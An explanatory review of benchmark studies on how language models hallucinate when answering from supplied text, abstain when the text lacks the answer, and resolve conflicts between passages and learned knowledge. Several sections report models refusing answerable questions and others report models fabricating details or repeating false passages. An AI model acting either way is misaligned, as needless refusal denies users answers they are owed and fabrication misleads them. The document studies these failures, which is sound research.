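Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, did test such models, using their unified definition of hallucination. They built worlds in which they control what is true and how much of it the model sees. One is a map of rooms with balls, keys, doors, fires and floods, and another is a chessboard. The third is a record, up to 60,000 characters long, of the commands and output from an AI agent doing software tasks on a Linux computer.

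In each world, some questions only require the model to read what is in view. Memory questions require it to keep track of earlier observations or moves, and causal questions mostly require it to work out the result of an action. The table gives the error rates of two models with thinking turned on.

| World | GPT-5.5: reading / memory / causal | Claude Opus 4.6: reading / memory / causal |
|---|---|---|
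| Rooms | 0.4% / 5.9% / 25.3% | 1.7% / 3.8% / 25.2% |
| Chess | 0.0% / 0.0% / 1.0% | 22.7% / 2.1% / 48.0% |
| Linux record | 0.9% / 2.8% / 0.9% | 9.5% / 10.2% / 10.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that frontier models have nearly stopped making errors about directly observed information. That is true of GPT-5.5, and of Opus 4.6 in the rooms. The chess questions in this category are labeled "reading", but they are harder than simple reading. The board contains all the information needed, but the model must still apply the rules to determine whether one piece can capture another or whether a piece has a defender.

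Of these three kinds of question, GPT-5.5 made errors most often when predicting events in the rooms, such as which tiles a flood would leave passable. Models that otherwise look similar differ on predictions like these. In the flood level, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 made no errors, while OpenAI's o3 was wrong 43% of the time.

The format of the supplied information also mattered. GPT-5.5's error rate was 1.1% when the prompt listed the objects in a room and 3.1% when it drew the room as a grid of characters. For the older GPT-4o, the rates were 6.8% and 13.6%. Adding correct text could even increase errors. In one level, Opus 4.6 was wrong 28.4% of the time without a notice board and 42.0% of the time with an accurate one. Liu and colleagues think written rules can distract a model from working out what it has observed.

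Thinking had mixed effects. It lowered GPT-5.5's error rate on the chess questions from 48.3% to 0.3%. Many of these questions have yes-or-no answers, so the rate without thinking is not much better than guessing. But in the rooms, thinking raised Opus 4.6's error rate on causal questions from 20.1% to 25.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to make up intermediate events. The comparison is not entirely fair to models without thinking, which had 256 tokens for their output, while the others had an additional 16,000 for thinking.

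### Writing only what the prompt supports

RIKER and HalluWorld use questions with short answers. Longer texts give a model more room to add things. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, gave models a list of short, self-contained claims and asked for a biography, an explanation or a summary that used nothing else. The claims did not contradict or repeat one another, and there were enough of them for the task. An AI model then split each response into claims and checked them against the list:

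precision = supported claims in the response / all claims in the response

recall = supplied claims that appear in the response / all supplied claims

The paper's main result is that even the best models hallucinate in over 70% of outputs. This figure comes from six tasks in which the response had to include every supplied claim and add no others, so leaving a claim out counted as a hallucination. A biography that included 19 of 20 supplied claims and nothing else would have failed, although it contained no false or unsupported statement.

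Two other tasks let the model choose which claims to use, so only added claims counted as errors. The best model, GPT-4o, made at least one unsupported claim in 32.3% of its responses. On average, about one claim in ten was unsupported. The share of responses with an unsupported claim was 16% for news summaries of 20 to 25 words and 49% for answers drawn from long documents. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

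The measure can also count valid inferences as unsupported, because the checker accepts a claim only if it means the same as one of the supplied claims. If the list includes the claims that a writer was born in 1950 and published a first novel in 1980, the checker could reject the claim that the writer published it at about 30.

Training can reduce additions, as He et al. found using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. For some training examples, they removed random claims from the list and had the model write a new response from the rest. The original response then served as an example of what to avoid, because it contained statements that the shortened list did not support. On the two tasks that counted only additions, training raised average precision from 73.6% to 93.3%. The share of fully supported responses rose from 36.7% to 52.9%, so almost half still contained additions.

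### How the errors arise

Suppose a prompt contains two leases. Ruiz pays $2,100 a month until 31 May 2027. Okafor pays $2,600 and has paid a pet deposit of $400. A model given this prompt could make several kinds of error about Ruiz's lease.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Merging two passages | "Ruiz pays $2,600 a month." |
| Adding plausible detail | "Ruiz pays $2,100 on the first of each month." |
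| Losing a fact | "Ruiz pays about $2,000 a month," or "The leases don't give Ruiz's rent." |
| Drawing an unsupported inference | "Ruiz is moving out in May 2027." |

In a **merging** error, the wrong answer is present in the prompt, so a quick search for "$2,600" would seem to confirm it. One level of HalluWorld isolates this error by showing a model objects in several rooms and later asking about their properties. When the rooms were drawn as grids, even strong models correctly identified which objects were present but often gave them the wrong properties. RIKER's longer archives give a model more chances to make this mistake because they contain more leases, from 10 at 32,000 tokens to 60 at 200,000. The effect of length in RIKER therefore comes partly from having more similar documents.

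A model may add a detail that the prompt doesn't contain, such as that rent is due on the first of the month. Rent is often due then, so the addition sounds right and may be true. The wording of a prompt can encourage such additions. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that answers from retrieved documents. When the developers changed the prompt to stop Google's Gemma 4 from deflecting questions, failures caused by refusals fell from 27 to 7, but unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55.

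*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, 2025) found that unsupported content in long summaries is especially common near the end. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) found, in a different set of responses, that an unfaithful sentence hardly changed the chance that the next one would be unfaithful, so the increase near the end may not come from one error leading to another.

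A model may fail to find a fact in a long prompt, or find it and still fail to use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding to separate these two failures. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the prompts grew longer, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. It fell similarly when the evidence came immediately before the question. The paper proposes having the model recite the evidence first, then solve the problem from this shorter text. The measured drops include failures other than fabrication.

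**Unsupported inference.** A model might read that Ruiz's lease ends in May 2027 and conclude that Ruiz will move out then, even though Ruiz might renew it. HalluWorld's causal questions test for a related error, in which the prompt supports one conclusion and the model draws another. Fan and colleagues would class some of these errors as reasoning mistakes. GPT-5.5's results in the rooms would look much better without the causal questions.

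### Hallucination or disobedience?

Some of these count as errors only because the prompt limits the model to the supplied text. If the model adds a true fact from outside that text, Fan and colleagues would call it a failure to follow the instruction, not a hallucination. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) instead counts any response that fails to meet an instruction as a faithfulness hallucination, even if its facts are right. That definition seems too broad, since it would include an accurate summary that runs over its word limit.

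The objection applies most strongly to the results of He and colleagues, who checked responses only against the supplied claims, so their figures don't show how many of the additions were false. A low score can also reflect refusals rather than fabrication. One task asked for biographies that gave one famous person's achievements to another, such as Oscar Wilde discovering quantum mechanics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, which combines precision and recall, was 93.1% for the ordinary biographies and 1.0% for the altered ones, because it consistently refused to write the false ones.

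RIKER's results are much less open to the objection because its tenants are invented, so the model can't be adding something true that it learned elsewhere. If it gives a rent for a tenant who doesn't exist in the documents, or gives a tenant who does exist the rent from the wrong lease, the answer is wrong whatever the prompt says about sources. HalluWorld's rooms are also invented, so the same reasoning applies to wrong answers about which doors are open.

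Firmer instructions can reduce the remaining errors, but they can also stop models from giving answers that the prompt contains, which suggests that the errors are not simply a failure to follow instructions. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reported that telling models not to make things up made them more faithful on long prompts. But much of ChatGPT-5-mini's improvement on complex prompts came from refusing to answer, including when the prompt contained the answer. In *MisleadQA* (2026), models given only the correct passage chose the right answer 98.7% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 91.3% under one that told them to rely on the passage and abstain if it did not apply.

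Information that a model adds to the supplied document can matter to users even when it is true. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that readers can't check these additions against the document, and that a model that fills gaps from stored knowledge will sometimes add something false. A tester could measure how often this happens by checking every unsupported addition against outside sources and reporting the true and false ones separately.

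## What models do when the prompt lacks the answer

A search often finds text on the right subject that doesn't answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with a trivia question about which famous laboratory housed room 404, the supposed origin of the web's "404" error code. A passage that places the room at CERN answers the question, but a closely related one might only explain that 404 errors come from mistyped addresses and moved pages.

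Adding a related passage that lacks the answer to the prompt can make a model answer when it might otherwise say it doesn't know. How often this happens depends on what the passage contains and how clearly the prompt allows the model to abstain.

### Sufficient context

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition that helps distinguish between a model that was given inadequate text and one that misread adequate text. A text is sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. "Plausible" means that the answer is the right kind of thing, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a page that wrongly names Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate is sufficient context for a question about who won. A system can therefore apply the definition while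 it is running, without knowing the correct answer.

The formal wording is loose, since many passages leave some answer plausible. Joren and colleagues tighten it with rulings on three kinds of hard case:

- **Several steps.** The model may have to combine facts, but the text must supply every link. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't settle where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.
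- **An ambiguous question.** "What sport does Mia play?" could be about two people. The context is sufficient if it tells them apart and answers for both, for example by giving basketball for Mia from New York and volleyball for Mia from California.
- **Ambiguous text.** "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille does.

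Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled the questions in bulk, using the definition and one worked example. For each question, it listed the smaller questions it would need to answer, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, answered them from the text, and then gave a verdict. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text was right 81% of the time, but that method requires already knowing the answer.

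### Results from 2024

Joren and colleagues used three sets of questions. FreshQA has 452 questions about facts that change over time, with hand-picked web pages as context. They also used 500 questions from HotPotQA and retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each. Another 500 came from Musique, whose questions each require combining two to four facts and come with 20 text snippets. The labelling model classified the context as sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but only 44.6% of the Musique ones.

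The table shows the share of questions that four models answered correctly with sufficient and with insufficient context. All four date from 2024.

| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.1% / 44.1% | 83.4% / 61.4% | 71.9% / 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% / 41.2% | 83.4% / 49.5% | 67.5% / 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% / 33.3% | 74.0% / 40.4% | 66.7% / 38.3% |
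| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% / 6.9% | 23.3% / 10.1% | 64.1% / 37.9% |

Joren and colleagues say in their summary that the three larger models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, but their detailed figures range from 33% to 61%.

Adding context lowered the share of questions that models abstained on from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may make a model more confident. But a model should abstain less when the context contains the answer, so these figures alone don't show that context did harm.

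Rashtchian and Juan report a more alarming change for Gemma, which gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. However, the two percentages appear to cover different questions. The paper's charts show results with no context for a whole question set, but results with insufficient context only for the questions whose passages lacked the information needed to answer them, and those questions are probably harder.

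The paper reports how often the small open model Mistral 7B answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained on the same questions with and without retrieved text. On Musique, adding the text cut abstentions from 29.8% to 11.8%, raised correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%, and slightly reduced wrong answers, from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotPotQA, wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. Retrieval reduced this model's errors on both datasets even though much of the text was insufficient to answer the questions.

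Joren and colleagues also conclude that models given insufficient context hallucinate more often than they abstain, especially on questions with several steps. But on the 52 human-labelled cases with insufficient context, the five models tested abstained more often (50–73% of the time) than they hallucinated (15–40%). They still hallucinated on 3–25% of the 63 human-labelled cases with sufficient context.

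### Why a partly relevant passage is hard to handle

A passage that lacks the answer may still help a model find it. One question in the study asks about an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* and her role in the television series *Married... with Children*. The supplied text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model that remembers the series can supply the missing step. Such passages helped even with questions that the models had failed without any supplied text. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that a Wikipedia passage without the answer often let a model recall it. Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the sets include yes-or-no questions and choices between two bands.

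The same kind of clue can also lead a model to guess wrong. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) studied passages that name a broad category when the question asks for one member of it. They wrote 856 multiple-choice questions about which disease a drug treats or should not be used with. Each offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". Some passages named the exact disease, some only its family, and others neither. For moxifloxacin, the reference answer is *Klebsiella* pneumonia, but the passage says only that the drug treats pneumonia. All five models tested chose some form of bacterial pneumonia rather than abstaining.

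For the main comparison, Rayeed and colleagues used three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured how much each kind of passage changed abstention compared with the same questions asked closed-book:

- with a passage that named neither the disease nor its family, abstention rose by 28.5 points;
- with a passage that named only the family, it rose by 14.7 points.

Their main result is the 13.8-point difference, and about half of the extra answers were wrong. Both kinds of passage still made the models abstain more than they did with no passage, the reverse of what Joren and colleagues found. Naming the family removed about half of the increase in abstention that an uninformative passage caused. But in a second test, about which species eat, infect or pollinate others, naming only the family or genus left abstention 2.3 points below the closed-book rate.

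Rayeed and colleagues edited passages for 130 of the drug questions and confirmed that the clue was responsible. When they replaced the exact disease with its family name, the models abstained 17.4 points less than when they deleted the sentence. Wrong answers rose by 5.1 points, so correct answers must have risen by about 12 points.

The multiple-choice format makes such clues more useful, because the name of a disease family can rule out some of the options. When Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 questions without options, no model named the exact disease from a passage that gave only the family. Between 17.5% and 45% of the answers named the family. These answers are vague, but they are not hallucinations because the text supports them.

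### Newer models

Models from 2025 usually decline to answer when the prompt clearly tells them to and the answer is simply absent. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 54 questions about invented companies, products and people, each with and without the passages that answered it. Six more questions had contradictory or cut-off passages. The prompt told the models to say so when the evidence was missing. The ranges in the table cover the Japanese and English versions of the test, and the last column averages them.

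| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained although the text held the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95–97% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 90–93% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80–88% | 4.6% |
| o3 | 82–83% | 4.6% |

With only 60 questions that called for abstention, small differences between models mean little, but Claude Sonnet 4 was clearly the most cautious.

Even small models can reliably abstain when the prompt plainly lacks the answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three open models five highly ranked search passages that lacked the answer. When told to abstain if the context was insufficient, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. Without that instruction, they answered less than 4% in every case but one, where Microsoft's Phi-4-mini answered 26.7%. The required output format may have helped, because every response had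 to state a decision to answer or abstain. The same models did far worse when a passage contained false information.

Models have more trouble with subtler gaps. *RefusalBench* (2025), by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, started with questions that models could answer from a passage, then used AI models to introduce flaws such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a false premise. A refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason. The best scores were 73.0% with one document (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1). Models declined more often than these scores suggest, but many refused for the wrong reason. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time in the single-document test, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions (a correlation of −0.78).

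It is unclear whether thinking helps models abstain when the prompt lacks the answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that two open models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The fine-tuned models often made up the missing context and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. In RefusalBench, extra thinking changed Claude Sonnet 4's refusal accuracy by less than 1 point.

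The most recent results suggest that abstention still depends more on a model's general caution than on whether an answer is available, though they don't involve retrieved text. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice science questions and retested eight models. Abstention rose by 5 points on average and by 11 at most. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra.

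### Questions that a collection cannot answer

Companies usually buy a complete retrieval product, which combines a model with its own search and instructions. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three such products in August 2026. They gave each one the same 1,000 web documents, one for each of 1,000 short factual questions, and asked every question three times. For 18 of the questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions as "knowledge-gap canaries", which a product that answers only from the documents should decline.

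| Product and model | Canary questions answered | False answers among these | Correct, all questions | Abstained, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 20 | 96.8% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 | 94.8% | 3.3% |
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 3 | 86.6% | 11.1% |

All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product answered the fewest canary questions. They disclose this and have published their logs, and OpenAI's product had the best overall score in their study. CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI differed by only about one canary question out of 18, so only Google's result is clearly different from the others. The paper elsewhere gives the range as 0–98%, but the lowest measured rate was 16.7%.

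In the study by do Rosario and colleagues, every answer to a canary question counts as a violation, even a true one. Most of the answers from Google's product were true, presumably because Gemini had learned the facts in training. If only false answers count as hallucinations, the rates are 37% for Google, 11% for OpenAI and 6% for CustomGPT.ai. The researchers expect more of these answers to be false when the documents are private, since a model can't have learned their contents in training, but they did not test this.

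They attribute the differences to each product's policy for answering or declining. Outside the canary questions, 89% of CustomGPT.ai's abstentions came when its search returned no sources. Google's search attached text to nearly every request, and its product nearly always answered, even though its instructions included wording for declining and CustomGPT.ai's did not. The products also used different models, so the test can't show how much of the difference comes from policy.

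On this test, caution reduced correct answers far more than wrong ones. Over all 1,000 questions, CustomGPT.ai's product gave about 10 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than Google's, while its wrong answers were lower by less than 1 per 100.

### What it costs to make models abstain

The simplest rule is to decline whenever the context is insufficient. On Musique, this rule would apply to 55.4% of the questions, and GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those correctly. The rule would therefore lose 34 correct answers per 100 questions to prevent at most 21 wrong ones.

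Joren and colleagues instead proposed selective answering, which combines the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. They trained a logistic regression on past answers to predict hallucinations:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency

Sufficiency is either 1 or 0, and training determines the values of a, b and c. The operator chooses a maximum risk, and the system withholds any answer whose risk exceeds it. Lowering the maximum reduces coverage (the share of questions answered) but usually raises accuracy on the answers given.

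For Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotPotQA, adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy by more than 5 points over confidence alone when the model answered about 70% of questions. That is roughly 3.5 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions asked. For Gemma on Musique, the label's learned weight, c, was zero, so the label had no effect.

Confidence is also least reliable for partly relevant passages. Rayeed and colleagues compared random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model was more confident in the correct answer 73–87% of the time when the passage named the disease, but only 59–72% when the passage named just the family.

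**Instructions to abstain** cost several correct answers per 100 questions when the text is adequate.

| Test | Correct answers lost with adequate text | Effect with inadequate text |
|---|---|---|
| Setiawan | About 6 per 100 | Almost no answers when the passages lacked the answer |
| Rayeed and colleagues | 6.3 per 100 | 15.2 points more abstention when the passage named only the family |

In Setiawan's test, the instruction also removed slightly more wrong answers than correct ones when the text was adequate, so some of the extra caution was useful. The instruction in *MisleadQA* similarly removed some correct answers.

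*Less but Sufficient* (2026) tested models on short lists of facts and found that giving them the option to abstain lowered their scores by 2.5 to 5.7 points. Even with that option, the models answered 25–43% of the time when no answer followed from the facts. They also abstained unnecessarily. On puzzles about family relationships, one model called 52.7% of consistent, answerable sets of facts insufficient. When the researchers supplied the rules for combining relationships, that share fell to 9.8%, and the model still recognised 98.5% of the sets from which they had removed needed facts.

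**Training to abstain** has had mixed results. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved text, replacing the answers to 400 questions that had insufficient context with "I don't know". On Musique, correct answers fell from 28.8% to 23.0%, abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning on the real answers alone had eliminated abstention, so the "I don't know" examples only partly offset the rest of the training, which had taught the model to answer. Gekhman and colleagues had much better results in their closed-book experiment, but they replaced the answers to half of their examples.

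Training on pairs of better and worse responses looks more promising. Muhamed and colleagues found that versions of the open OLMo models trained this way refused more accurately than versions trained only on example answers. Refusal accuracy was 3.4 times as high for the 7-billion-parameter model, but even the largest version reached only 19.3%.

A system can also keep searching. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of a question about the specifications of a server used in a project. The project's documents give only the server's ID, so the system must search again using that ID. But more searching can bring in more irrelevant text, and Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) found in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* that irrelevant text makes answers worse.

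For passages that name only a category, Rayeed and colleagues looked up the category's members in a medical database. When the lookup used the right disease family, the list contained the answer 98.5% of the time. But when a model had to identify the family from the passage, the whole process produced a correct answer for only 26.8% of the questions.

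## When the prompt contradicts what the model has learned

When a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, the model can make two kinds of error. It may repeat a false claim from the passage even though it would have answered correctly without the passage, or it may rely on outdated or false information from training instead of a correct passage.

A model makes the first error if it normally names Fosse as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature but answers "Murakami" after reading the faulty web page. A model trained before the 2024 Olympics makes the second error if it reads a correct report on the Paris games but still names Tokyo as the latest host.

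### Why no fixed rule avoids both errors

Suppose a developer could set t, the share of conflicts in which a model follows the passage, but the setting took no account of which source was right. Let p be the share of conflicts in which the passage is right, and m the share in which the memory is right. The two errors then occur at these rates:

false passage repeated despite a correct memory = t × m

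correct passage overridden by a false memory = (1 − t) × p

Raising t makes the model override fewer correct passages but repeat more false ones. Suppose that in 100 conflicts the passage is right 80 times, the model's memory 15 times and neither 5 times. A model that always follows the passage repeats 15 falsehoods it could have avoided, while one that always follows its memory overrides 80 correct passages. A model that follows the passage half the time would, on average, repeat 7.5 avoidable falsehoods and override 40 correct passages. The best fixed setting here is therefore to always follow the passage.

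Both rates can fall together only if the model chooses between the prompt and what it learned case by case, for example based on how confident it is in what it learned or how plausible the passage looks.

How much a model should rely on the passage rather than its stored knowledge also depends on the task. *Task Matters* tested open models on tasks that require different amounts of stored knowledge. Repeating the passage or adding an explanation made the models rely more on the passage, which helped on tasks that needed only the passage but hurt on tasks that also needed stored knowledge.

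### True, false and misapplied passages

*MisleadQA* (October 2026) tests the first error with three kinds of passage for each question. One question is about Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25 an hour.

- **G**, the "gold" passage, gives $4.25 for that date. It is true and answers the question.
- **S**, the out-of-scope passage, gives $5.15 for 1 January 1998. It is true but concerns the wrong date.
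- **F**, the false passage, gives $5.15 for 1 January 1997.

S and F both point to $5.15, which the researchers call the lure. Each question has five options: the right answer, the lure, two other wrong answers and "Insufficient information". Six open models with 8 to 32 billion weights answered 959 such questions under eight conditions. One condition had no passage, and the other seven had one or two passages.

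| Passages, in order | Correct | Lured | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 22.6% | 8.8% |
| G | 98.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| S | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% |
| F | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% |
| G, then S | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| S, then G | 98.3% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| G, then F | 95.2% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| F, then G | 58.9% | 38.1% | 2.7% |

The first two rows cover all 959 questions. The other rows cover only questions that the model answered correctly with no passage, so every lured answer there replaced a correct one. The rows with two passages also leave out the few questions that the model got wrong with G alone.

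The false passage alone changed three quarters of the correct answers to the lure. The true passage about the wrong date, place or person did so less often on average. With that passage alone, OLMo 2 chose the lure 72.8% of the time, while the other five models chose it 16–26% of the time.

Models often failed to detect that S did not apply. For 200 of the questions, they were asked separately whether S applied, and they correctly answered no only 62.4% of the time, even though the passage stated its date, place or subject. Even when a model detected the mismatch, it chose the lure for 20.3% of the questions it had answered correctly with no passage.

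Adding G nearly eliminated the errors that S caused, since the two passages don't contradict each other. F and G do contradict each other, and their order made a large difference. Models chose the lure 3.9% of the time when G, the correct passage, came first and 38.1% of the time when F, the false one, did. Search systems usually put the passage they rank highest first, so a false page could do more harm at the top of the results than lower down. But the passages in this test came after the question, so the first passage was also the closest to it, and the researchers can't tell whether coming first or being closest to the question mattered.

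Some of the "known" answers were probably lucky guesses. On each set of 200 minimum-wage questions, the models got between 66 and 96 right with no passage, while guessing at random among the four wages would get about 50. On these questions, F led to the lure 98–100% of the time. A stricter check on 200 questions from the whole test kept only those that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders. The rate for F fell from 71.1% to 57.9%, and the rate for S from 27.7% to 17.6%. These lower figures are probably closer to how often a passage overrides something the model really knows.

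### Telling models to follow the context

The researchers then told the models to use only passages that applied to the exact subject and time of the question, not to correct the passages from outside knowledge, and to abstain if the applicable evidence was missing or contradictory. The table shows the results before and after they added this instruction. Where there were two passages, the results are averaged over both passage orders.

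| Passages | Correct | Lured | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 98.7% → 91.3% | 0.6% → 3.1% | 0.2% → 0.8% |
| S | 56.8% → 7.0% | 29.3% → 15.1% | 12.2% → 77.9% |
| F | 17.9% → 13.9% | 75.4% → 69.4% | 6.4% → 13.2% |
| G and S | 98.8% → 93.8% | 0.9% → 1.9% | 0.0% → 2.0% |
| G and F | 77.1% → 42.3% | 21.0% → 12.6% | 1.7% → 44.5% |

With S alone, the instruction removed about 14 lured answers and 50 correct ones per 100 questions. The models were mostly following the instruction, because S doesn't apply and they weren't supposed to answer from memory. But someone who only wanted the right answer would have been better off without the instruction.

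With F alone, a model that followed the instruction perfectly would repeat every falsehood, because F is the only applicable passage and the instruction forbids correcting it.

With G and F together, the instruction calls for abstention. Gemma 3 abstained 99% of the time and the largest Qwen model only 7%, so the same wording can affect models very differently. *MisleadQA* tested no proprietary models and turned off thinking in the Qwen models, and each passage made a single claim. Frontier models that reason before answering may do better.

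### One planted falsehood among five passages

Setiawan's August 2026 study, which found that small models reliably abstain when the passages lack the answer, also tested them on false passages. For 532 questions, Setiawan replaced the answer in a correct passage with a wrong one, usually of the same type. For the question "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you'?", "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer". Setiawan then put the altered passage in the prompt with four others that lacked the answer.

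Of the 2,350 answers the models gave, 59.6% repeated the planted falsehood, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct. These figures are pooled over three models and five methods of deciding when to abstain. The models abstained in about 70% of the 7,980 trials, so they repeated the planted falsehood in about 18% of all trials.

The instruction to abstain worked well when the answer was missing but was far less effective when the passage was false. The models still answered 41.6% of the questions, and asking them to reason first about whether the context was sufficient lowered this only to 37.8%. A false passage still contains enough information to answer the question, so it meets the condition these instructions set.

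The 4.3% figure is low partly because models usually had no correct memory to fall back on. Without passages, they got only 12.0% of these questions right. The prompts also told them to answer only from the passages, so a model had to break the instructions to give the right answer from memory. The experiment is better evidence about failure to abstain than about models repeating falsehoods that contradict what they have learned.

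One of the five methods used the model's memory as a check. The model answered once with the passages and once without, and the system abstained if the answer from memory was different and reasonably confident. This reduced the rate of answers based on misleading passages to 13.3%. But with good passages, it also made the system abstain on 49.8% of the questions that the model had answered correctly. The two answers often differed because the one from memory was wrong or because they were worded differently.

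### Confidence and implausibility

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, accepted a false passage and how often they rejected a correct one. They argue that a test needs both kinds of conflict, because a model could get a perfect score on a test with only false passages by ignoring every passage. Their 1,294 questions covered drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered with no passage, with the correct passage, and with versions of the passage that contained a wrong answer.

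The models were much more likely to repeat a false answer from the page than to override a correct one. When only their own answer was right, they gave the page's false answer in 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of cases. They kept their own wrong answer in 4–7% of cases where only the page was right.

These results allow a rough estimate of how many false pages GPT-4o could tolerate before it would do better with no pages at all. It answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a page and 94.1% with the correct one. When its memory was right and the page was false, it kept the right answer 32.7% of the time. If a share q of the pages is false, its accuracy is about

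(1 − q) × 94.1% + q × 46.7% × 32.7%

This falls to 46.7% when q is about 60%. Supplying pages would therefore have raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions unless more than about 60% of the pages were false. The estimate depends on the test's mix of subtle and absurd errors, and on its use of questions where the model's memory was often wrong.

Wu and colleagues also looked at how a model's confidence affected whether it followed the page or its memory. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its answer without a page. When this probability was 10 percentage points higher, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the page, depending on the model and subject. Even at the highest rate, going from no confidence to complete certainty would make the model only 45 points less likely to follow the page.

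Models were also less likely to follow a page whose answer was further from the truth. The researchers multiplied numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, fictitious or comical ones. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when given no page. It followed the page when the listed dose was 30 or 45 mg, but still answered 20 mg when the listed dose was 3, 12 or 300 mg. A model can reject an implausible falsehood and still give a wrong answer, because what it learned in training is also wrong.

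Wu and colleagues built a simple correction based on the model's confidence. The system generates one answer with the page and one without, and keeps the one with the higher confidence. Because confidence is nearly always high when the model has a page, a better version compares how each answer's confidence ranks among answers of the same kind. With both kinds of conflict weighted equally, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, whereas always choosing the page or always choosing memory would score at most 50%. The model repeated a false page despite a correct memory in 10.7% of conflicts, down from 30.4%, but overrode a correct page with a false memory in 8.5%, up from 2.1%. Using confidence clearly helped, though it partly traded one error for the other.

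### How the two sources meet inside a model

At each position in the text, a model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it. When the model is about to produce a word, the process is roughly as follows:

1. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, give each earlier token a weight.
2. Some of them, known as copying heads, carry information from the heavily weighted tokens to the current position, which raises the scores of those tokens.
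3. Feed-forward layers respond to patterns in the residual stream and add associations learned in training.
4. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

The final scores can be written as a sum:

scores = contributions of attention heads + contributions of feed-forward layers + contribution of the current token itself

Suppose the prompt contains the page that wrongly names Murakami. If the copying heads put "Murakami" 4 points ahead of "Fosse" and the feed-forward layers reduce that lead by 3, "Murakami" is still 1 point ahead, which makes it e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. If a stronger association reduces the lead by 5 instead, "Fosse" is 1 point ahead. This would explain why models in *ClashEval* were less likely to adopt a false page's answer when they were more confident in their own, although the study did not examine the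 models' internal workings.

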